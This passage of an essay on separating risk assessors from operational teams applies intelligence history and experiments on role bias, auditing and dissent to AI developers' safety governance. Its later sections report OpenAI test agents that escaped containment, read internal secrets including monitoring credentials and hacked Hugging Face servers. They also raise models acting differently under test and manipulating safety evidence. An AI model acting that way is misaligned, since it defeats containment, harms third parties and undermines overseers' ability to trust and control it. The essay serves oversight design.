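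The same chapter describes analysts who did not know colleagues elsewhere were doing similar work and could not get important reports from other agencies. When officials tried to build a directory of analysts' skills, agencies supplied information on the condition that other agencies could not see it. Offices this isolated may disagree simply because each has read only part of the evidence. The commission wanted analysts to share data and computer systems but still reach their own judgements.

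The commission proposed "mission managers", senior officials who would each oversee intelligence on one important subject. They would find gaps in the evidence, bring in experts from different agencies and make sure that policy-makers heard competing views. The commission hoped that having managers do little analysis themselves would prevent them from imposing a single opinion. It admitted that a manager with strong views might reduce competition anyway, and said that a manager who disagreed with the analysts should add a separate opinion rather than silence theirs. Thomas Fingar, who had headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, later took charge of analysis for the whole intelligence community. In an introduction to the essay collection *The Future of Intelligence*, Immerman (2023) reports Fingar's view that the community's effectiveness depends on the balance between competition,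 integration and collaboration.

Sharing data would have helped Brian Jones's experts in London, who never saw the crucial report on Iraqi chemical weapons. But sharing can also spread one bad source through every office, as happened with the refugee's account of mobile plants. Agencies are often most reluctant to share the details that would let other analysts judge such a source, because those details could identify him.

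## Experiments on roles, payment and dissent

The separate staffs that disagreed about bombing, missiles and Iraq differed in beliefs, expertise and access to sources, as well as in whom they worked for. An experimenter can give everyone the same evidence and randomly assign who works for whom, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the assignment. No known experiment has done this with a national warning staff. Researchers have tested smaller parts of the problem, mostly on students and in one case on the auditors of several hundred factories.

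### Knowing one's side before reading the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and three colleagues tested whether people read a case differently once they know which side they are on. Another economist, Autor, describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two participants each read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Both knew that they had identical papers. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a one-dollar bonus if the guess was within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and their legal costs rose every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's real award of $30,560 applied, and both paid further costs.

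Some of the 94 pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony. The others learned their roles only after they had read it and guessed what the judge would award. Among the pairs who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists expected an award about $18,600 higher than the drivers did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among the others, the gap was about $6,900, which could be due to chance because nobody had a role when they guessed, and only 6% failed to settle.

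An analyst who joins the army's headquarters in the river example is in the first position, because he knows which answer the war plan needs before he opens the report on the flatcars. Babcock and her colleagues expected this order to matter because it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate. If they were right, a service could get some of the benefit of separation by having analysts record a first estimate before they learn of the plan. The analysts could learn later what their own forces were doing, which Grabo thought they needed to know.

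However, the size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. A statistical comparison that took account of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments explained the fall in settlements. Weighing arguments in this way is similar to explaining away a report, as an analyst might, but the benefit of a reform is likely to be smaller than the original figures suggest.

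The participants also had money at stake in the outcome, which an analyst usually does not. Spamann (2024) warns that being a party to a dispute may involve different psychological processes from advocating for a party. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a closer parallel to intelligence work, an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read. Participants investigated a case of alleged cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side they had been assigned. This result suggests that the same instruction, which many organisations give their analysts, has little effect on its own.

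A more specific instruction worked better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) repeated the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs, all of whom knew their roles from the start. Before negotiating, some were warned that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and were asked to list those weaknesses. With the exercise, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without it. This supports Shlaim's advice that analysts should write down their assumptions. But these participants had held their positions for less than an afternoon and lost nothing by criticising them, while an officer who lists the weaknesses in his general's plan may have more to lose.

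Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides chose different neighbouring districts as fair comparisons. Analysts also choose comparisons when they decide whether this autumn's troop movements resemble last year's exercise or the preparations for an earlier war. But the negotiators may have chosen theirs for tactical reasons, without believing they were fair.

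### Advisers who come to believe their clients

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the general knows how serious the threat is and chooses to understate it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined whether advisers with an interested client still form accurate opinions in private. They found that affiliation with a client influenced both people's public statements and their private judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private assessments matched closely enough for the researchers to conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

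Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had described an experiment of this kind in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. Participants acted as a fictional company's seller, its prospective buyer, or an auditor working for one of them, and all valued the company from the same information. The researchers later offered the auditors a reward for matching the valuation of impartial experts, but the sellers' auditors still gave figures about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors.

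This makes self-interest hard to distinguish from honest preconception. An analyst may first lean towards the army's view because he works for the army, and later hold it sincerely. By then, paying him to be accurate or promising him protection if he speaks out might not help, because he would have nothing different to report. This also fits Davis's impression that analysts who deny that pressure affects them often fail to notice when it does. Separation could therefore prevent some honest mistakes as well as dishonest ones, if it begins before the analyst forms a view.

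It is unclear how far the result applies to career analysts. Participants took on a client for a short exercise and had no professional reputation to protect. Years of training might help real analysts resist a client's view, but they might also absorb it more fully after working with the client for a long time. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

An expectation can also affect evidence before an analyst sees it. Autor summarises a 2003 experiment in which Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky asked participants to interrogate suspects about a staged theft. They told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Interrogators given the higher figure were more inclined to judge suspects guilty, but this proves little, because believing that figure should raise their initial estimate of guilt. The judgments of observers who listened to recordings of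 the interviews are more telling. They judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence.

That difference could be due to chance. The researchers put the probability of one at least this large at just under 8% if there were no real effect. If the effect is real, a separate assessment office could still inherit preconceptions from the people who collect its information. For example, the railway clerk's handler might be sure that the flatcars belong to an exercise and ask only about the exercise. A civilian analyst with no general above him could read the whole interview and still reach the handler's conclusion.

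### Gujarat: who pays the auditor

The largest relevant experiment took place among factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants have had to file a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times to measure pollution in their waste water and chimney gases. The auditors work outside the plant's chain of command but are not fully independent, because the plant chooses them, pays them and can replace them the following year.

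The system's safeguards were strong on paper, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found reasons to doubt that they worked. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. However, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The state's pollution regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely looked at them.

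The researchers and the regulator tried a different system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance placed 233 of them in the new system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
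- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings.

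| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings, for all pollutants, that auditors put within the limit compared with the colleges | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

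"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system reported 7% of particle readings above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Plants are very unlikely to have stayed just under the limit so often on audit days while being far from it on other days, so the researchers concluded that the auditors had made figures up. The new system removed most, but not all, of the false reporting.

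The last row is in standard deviations, which show how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.13 standard deviations was nearly 90% of the legal limit, so an error of 0.30 could easily make a plant in serious breach look acceptable.

The new system might have attracted more honest firms. The researchers could check this because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. A stricter comparison, which used the colleges' readings to allow for real differences in pollution, also showed a drop, but the result was less certain. Even so, most of the change seems to have come from the firms' circumstances rather than from which firms took part.

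### Was it independence or the rechecks?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment does not show what independence achieves by itself. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning of the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the bonus cannot explain the whole result. The early improvement could still have come from the rechecks.

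There is some evidence about the individual parts of the new system. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The bonus was not randomly assigned, so this figure depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. Late in the experiment, auditors whom the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system too, presumably because they realised a recheck could happen anywhere. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative.

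They argue that the parts work best together. If no one rechecked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee and go on inventing figures. Even with rechecks, lenient firms would have a good chance of being hired again unless auditors were assigned at random. An independently assigned auditor could not do the work if the fee did not cover the laboratory tests. Reformers who copy only the central fund, for example to pay the auditors of AI developers, cannot assume they will get the same result.

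Better reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The fall was concentrated among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This may be because the regulator was much more likely to punish large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate information had the most effect where someone was prepared to act on it, as Kent believed was true of warnings.

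The comparison with intelligence is weakest on whether a report can be checked. A college could put its own instruments into the same pipe and know within days whether the auditor was right, but nobody can recheck an estimate of what a foreign leader will decide. The Gujarat auditors also mostly seem to have known that their figures were false. They misreported out of self-interest, so the experiment provides little evidence about analysts who sincerely believe that an enemy is deterred.

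A service could still recheck some of the work by having an outside reader compare a random 20% of the raw reports with the summaries that reached the minister. If the army's analysts had explained away four reports about the southern bank, the reader would have about a 59% chance of drawing at least one of them. That would strongly deter deliberate omission. But a reader who also believed that nobody could bridge the river would probably agree with the army's summary.

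### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate should challenge a shared belief of that kind. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters if the advocate believes the argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their designs. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other group members also wanted to award a low sum. A third member either agreed or argued for a high one. The dissenter sometimes appeared to hold this view and sometimes argued for it after the experimenter had visibly asked them to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote all the messages in advance, so participants read identical arguments in both cases.

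When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced an assigned advocate tended to list thoughts that supported their original position. A follow-up experiment varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion and whether it matched the role. Sincere dissenters led to more and better solutions than any of the assigned ones. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't argue in the same way with someone who is only playing a part, so they have less reason to rethink their own views. She also points to older experiments in which a single challenger helped people break from an otherwise unanimous majority, even when the challenger was wrong.

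Research on management decisions seems at first to contradict this. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Results were less consistent for "dialectical inquiry", in which one side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Valacich and Schwenk later summarised past research more favourably in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, saying that both methods improved on the unchallenged expert.

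The two sets of findings are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned dissent with no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A minister with a single intelligence agency would probably gain something by appointing a devil's advocate, but more by hearing from someone who sincerely disagrees. Israel's Ipcha Mistabra department provides assigned dissent, although an officer there may come to believe the case he is making. A separate assessment staff could provide sincere dissent, but only if some of its members start from different beliefs, and Israel's agencies largely agreed about Hamas in 2023.

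Challenging an assessment also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. An agency judging a weapons programme over several years can accept that delay, but on the night of 5 October 1973 Israel had only hours before it was attacked.

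These experiments counted thoughts and solutions or asked judges to rate the quality of plans. None measured whether dissent makes people better at foreseeing attacks. In some related experiments the dissenter also had facts that the rest of the group lacked, so any benefit may have come from the facts. In an intelligence service, too, the benefit could come from what the dissenter knows. V., the Unit 8200 analyst who warned about Hamas's drills, disagreed with her superiors but had also compared the drills with Hamas's attack plan.

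### Accountability to whom?

Bomber Command's research section reported directly to its commander, and Aman's reviewers answered to the head of Aman. Whether such an arrangement makes people more careful depends on what they think the superior wants. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in their 1999 paper *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and wanted to know how people had reached their judgement.

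When people knew what the audience believed, they often moved towards its view. When they had already committed themselves to a decision, having to justify it made them defend it harder. An analyst who reports to a general with a well-known war plan or a prime minister with a well-known policy is therefore in a poor position to think critically. Inquiries hold people to account after they have committed themselves, which may help to explain why Zeira and Turner defended their records so firmly.

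The Gujarat auditors, who earned more for getting the right answer, had a definite answer to find and could reach it by doing an ordinary test properly. An analyst can reason well about a foreign leader and still be wrong. If a service punishes every wrong forecast, its analysts may learn to write forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. The Gujarat result therefore need not conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's preference for examining the reasoning rather than the outcome alone.

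### Measured accuracy

Some services have kept forecasts precise enough to score. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The probabilities they gave were also close to how often the events occurred. Their main fault was a tendency to express more doubt than their record justified, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most for policy.

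The analysts belonged to a central assessment office outside the armed forces, so the result shows that a separate staff can forecast well. Mandel and Barnes had no army unit answering the same questions, however, so they could not show that separation was the reason. Most of the forecasts also concerned ordinary political developments, for which the usual pattern is a good guide. The underconfidence is a particular concern for warning, because a minister who reads that an attack is "possible", when the analyst's record would support "probable", may decide to wait.

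No study published since 2020 appears to compare intelligence analysts' accuracy by their place in an organisation. The 2016 American review that rated a naval office below the wider intelligence community is still one of the few comparisons. Duflo and colleagues cite a closer parallel from an American-style credit rating market. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied two teams in one rating agency that both judged bundles of debt known as CDOs. One team handled new ratings and was oriented towards business, while the other monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and where the two differed most, the agency was more likely to downgrade the CDO later. The teams shared an employer, so even partial separation inside one organisation may help. But nobody had assigned staff to the teams at random, and the monitoring team may have benefited from judging later.

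An intelligence service could run a better test using its regular work. It could give the same questions and raw reports to two randomly chosen groups of analysts, and tell only one group what the operational plan required. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% would take about 900 scorable forecasts from each group, if the forecasts were independent and the service wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The combined total of about 1,800 is somewhat more than Mandel and Barnes had, but a large service could collect that many over a few years.

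## Who assesses capability and risk inside AI developers

Companies that develop AI also have operational units and estimators. The operational units train the next model, build products on it and sell them, and they all plan on the assumption that the company will find the model safe enough to use and release. The estimators, usually called safety, evaluation or preparedness staff, test what the model can do and judge what harm could follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out which capabilities call for extra safeguards and, in varying detail, who decides whether a model has those capabilities.

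An unwelcome assessment can cost a developer money by delaying a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, so the assessors' finding can hold up training even when nobody plans to sell the model.

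These estimators have an easier job than military analysts in one respect, because they can repeat a test, or change the model and test it again, while nobody could rerun Egypt's decision to attack in 1973. But they have to predict what a very large number of people will do with the model after its release. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use, much as an army may hide its equipment when it expects a spy plane.

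### From the first test to the published report

Before a company can assess whether its new model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, someone has to choose the tests. All three companies do this themselves, though they may invite outside experts to contribute. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It explained that its most accurate tests changed often, which made it less practical for its board to approve them beforehand.

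The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task because the tester worded the request badly, gave it too few tools or stopped too early. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed, compared with less than 1% for a tester who tries a hundred times. A tight release date that limits the number of attempts could therefore produce a reassuring result without anyone hiding anything. This is filtering at the collection stage, as when nobody asked the railway clerk about the southern line.

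The companies know about this weakness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind tries to give its models the tools and computing power that later users are likely to have.

Somebody then has to compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI sets some scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a new level of danger, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Such judgement lets an expert take account of a badly designed test, but the wishes of people who need the model released can also influence it more easily. OpenAI limits that influence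 by sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one and the assessors still judge it to be far from the dangerous level, they may change the threshold. That is reasonable when the alert is too sensitive, but it also resembles what happened in 1973 with the CIA analysts who saw the sign they had been waiting for and decided to wait for another.

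Finally, the company decides what to do and publishes an account. OpenAI issues a report on each covered model and a system card, a description of the model's tests and safeguards, at launch. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Each company writes its own documents and chooses what to leave out, although Anthropic has promised to disclose that each omission exists.

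### Who can say no

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and drafting | Specialist teams under the head of safety | Internal subject experts | No team named |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually some outside experts | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum approves releases |
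| Power above the decision | Board committee can delay a release | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case | None named in the framework |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The leadership may reject the advice. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the leadership, can delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns.

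The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little about individual responsibility. Its section on the subject names two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, that must comply with the law, and refers readers to the older framework for the rest. It does not state who can stop a test already running.

OpenAI changed the reporting lines below its leadership in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service made a similar change in 1979, when it put the officers who checked agents' reports under the director who ran the agents.

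Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects. It matters whether anyone below Jain still compares evidence across subjects, because several offices can each hold part of a warning, as happened before Pearl Harbor. An attack on another company's computers, for example, is evidence about both hacking ability and loss of control.

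According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on condition that its directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Most company directors have no such duty. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, this is an attempt to give the decision-maker no preferred answer. The condition applies to the directors, though, not to the employees whose assessments they read.

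Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its procedure in more detail. Experts inside the company draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their criticism goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. This should protect dissent at the drafting stage. Under a similar procedure, the CIA analyst whose argument about German reunification nearly disappeared from his paper could have sent his objections up with the edited version.

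However, the board and trust normally see all this after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. Anthropic does not specify whether the officer may also run research, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Staff can report breaches of the policy to an executive who does not work for the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. This route would be less useful to an employee who thinks everyone followed the procedure and still underestimated the danger.

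Google DeepMind's framework leaves the most questions unanswered. When a model has reached a dangerous level, the company releases it only after an unnamed "governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) adds some detail: a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements it. A member of the research organisation GovAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that nobody outside can tell who may block a release or how the company settles disagreements between teams. The company may well have clear internal rules, but outsiders cannot check whether its assessors share a manager with the people who need the release.

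### Anthropic changes what a finding does

Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped this promise. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now lists what it plans to do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It would still delay a very capable model if it had clear evidence of a significant lead, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

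The change affects the estimators in two opposite ways. When a finding automatically blocks a release, everyone who wants the release has a reason to dispute the finding. If the company can acknowledge a serious risk and go ahead anyway, product teams have less to fear from an honest report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cites as an advantage that Anthropic can now signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. But the warning then has less force, just as accurate pollution readings in Gujarat mattered most where the regulator was prepared to punish the factory.

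Anthropic added a check where it is most likely to matter. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

Since February, the company has also twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if two years of normal AI progress happen in one year and automation is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI tools were making research much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it, they would have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would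 not consider the threshold crossed.

Anthropic's reason is sensible, since it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend is weaker evidence of that. But the company must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model past this threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, also propose changes to the policy that sets it. The board approves those changes after consulting the trust. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review even if no model has crossed the threshold, which makes this less of a problem.

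### A model that rates its own work

Anthropic plans to have AI search the records of its own AI development for security threats and other problems. Suppose a developer went further and asked its model to rate how much of the company's AI research the model had led. The ratings might be 5% in February and 30% in August.

This would have no real equivalent in the older cases, where even the most biased general did not rely on the enemy to count its own troops. The figure could be wrong without any deception by the model, which might give too much credit to fluent reports of finished work and too little to the person who chose the problem. If it made the same mistake in February and August, the level would be wrong but the rise would still be real. If the company used a newer model for the later ratings, the rise would be less certain too.

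Anthropic warns in its policy of a more serious version of the problem, in which AI systems widely used inside a developer could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety. The company thinks that once models can automate research, risk assessments should address whether much of the key evidence is suspect. A separate assessment team would not solve this if it relied on the same model to read its logs.

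People who had not seen the model's ratings could rate a random sample of the tasks, an inexpensive check modelled on the one in Gujarat. A sample of 100 would show whether the true share was near 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The raters would still have to agree on what counts as leading a piece of research, and ideally they would not own shares in the company.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

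In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long series of actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring.

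People inside OpenAI had noticed trouble well before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's findings about May and June. OpenAI's published timeline covers early July, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company discovered its own part in the breach.

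| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet | Testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, traced to agents using an improvised message board | The evaluation continued |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents put an internal software service out of action | By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access |
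| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identified the attack on its own service | It linked this to the tests and began revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found | It realised that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the same incident |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first signal and two weeks after the 27 June alert. The 8 July repair did not end the danger because the agents regained internet access the same day.

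OpenAI had therefore collected the contrary data, and at least one team had seen them. The warnings failed later, when somebody had to decide whether they justified stopping the test. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the people who saw the first signal had the authority to stop it. It would also help to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, since a company cannot complete its tests if it stops them at every alert.

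The case also does not fit the usual division between estimators and operational units. A capability test normally produces evidence about a danger, but this test was itself dangerous. The staff running it needed results, so a warning would have interrupted their work as it would an operational unit's plan. An office that assessed the risks of each release would not have covered the test, because no release was at issue. OpenAI had designed much of its oversight around releases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and only some risks from those it uses internally. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, so the company had apparently monitored its customers' use of its models more closely than its own most aggressive test.

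The exchange of 16 July shows another problem with scattered information. Grabo warned that analysts who do not know what their own forces are doing will misread the other side. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face whether they were among the victims, when their own agents were the attackers. OpenAI's records contained the answer, but nobody made the connection until 20 July.

The warnings came in May and June, before the July merger of safety and research, so if they are evidence against any arrangement, it is the earlier one. Axios also notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Three companies with different structures had the same kind of accident, which suggests they shared a belief about how well they could contain a model under test.

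OpenAI's remedies mostly concern detection and response. The company now monitors the agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, and plans to centralise its handling of incidents. Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the breach, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks (OpenAI, 2026). A central response team could have put the May report, the June alert and the July outage in one file, but it could have acted on them only if it had the authority to stop a test over the objections of the people running it.

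### What a withheld release would prove

The July breach does not show what OpenAI would do with an unwelcome result shortly before a release. It could, for example, withhold a new model after tests found that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do.

The safety teams now report to an executive who also runs research. If an unfavourable result still reached someone who could withhold the model, that would be evidence against the strongest case for separation. But the result would closely resemble the behaviour that led to the July breach, so nobody in charge could easily dismiss it as unlikely.

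The decision would therefore not prove much. After a public disaster, leaders pay attention to warnings about the same danger, and another breach would harm OpenAI far more than a late product. In the river example, an army that had just lost a province to a surprise crossing would probably listen to the next report of bridge sections. A harder test would be an unfamiliar danger, found in a model with an important launch date, after a year without incidents. Outsiders also hear more often about releases a company withholds than about unwelcome results it considers and sets aside.

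### Schuett's internal auditors

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a way to make such decisions less dependent on recent events. His paper *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) adapts a model that banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line consists of the managers who develop and deploy the product and are responsible for the risks they create. The second consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third consists of internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of senior management.

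In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate view of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He did not claim that an internal audit function would be enough.

An internal auditor would ask, for example, how many attempts the testers made, who received an alert and how long that person took to respond, but would not repeat the biological tests or estimate what a model could do. At OpenAI in June 2026, an auditor asking such questions might have found that there was no effective path from an alert to a halt, but would have been much less likely to find that everybody had misjudged how well the test environment could contain the agents.

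Developers have since adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and roughly yearly reviews by a third party, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but does not judge the substance of its decisions. Google DeepMind lists legal, compliance and safety reviews and steps for referring problems upwards, and OpenAI refers to continuing legal and compliance reviews. These descriptions include no permanent team of auditors who report directly to the board, the central point of Schuett's 2023 proposal. The 2025 European code of practice calls for developers to assign someone to provide assurance about their risk management, a duty close to Schuett's third line.

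Wildavsky would have expected this piecemeal adoption, because an organisation can accept a yearly check on its paperwork more easily than a permanent office that keeps asking whether its main activity is wise.

### Expertise, speed and shares

The most practical objection to separate estimators is that the builders know the model best. They know what it learned, which tools it works well with and which failures come from a badly written test. An independent tester without this knowledge may draw out less of the model's ability and report that the model is safer than it is, which is the error that separation is meant to prevent. Google DeepMind relies on the builders' knowledge when it judges whether a model can speed up AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try harder at this than it does.

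One possible compromise is modelled on Bomber Command's research section, which worked inside the command but had direct access to its chief. A developer could place its testers beside the training team but have somebody else set their pay, promotions and deadlines. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but for an outside employer, are another attempt to combine knowledge with independence.

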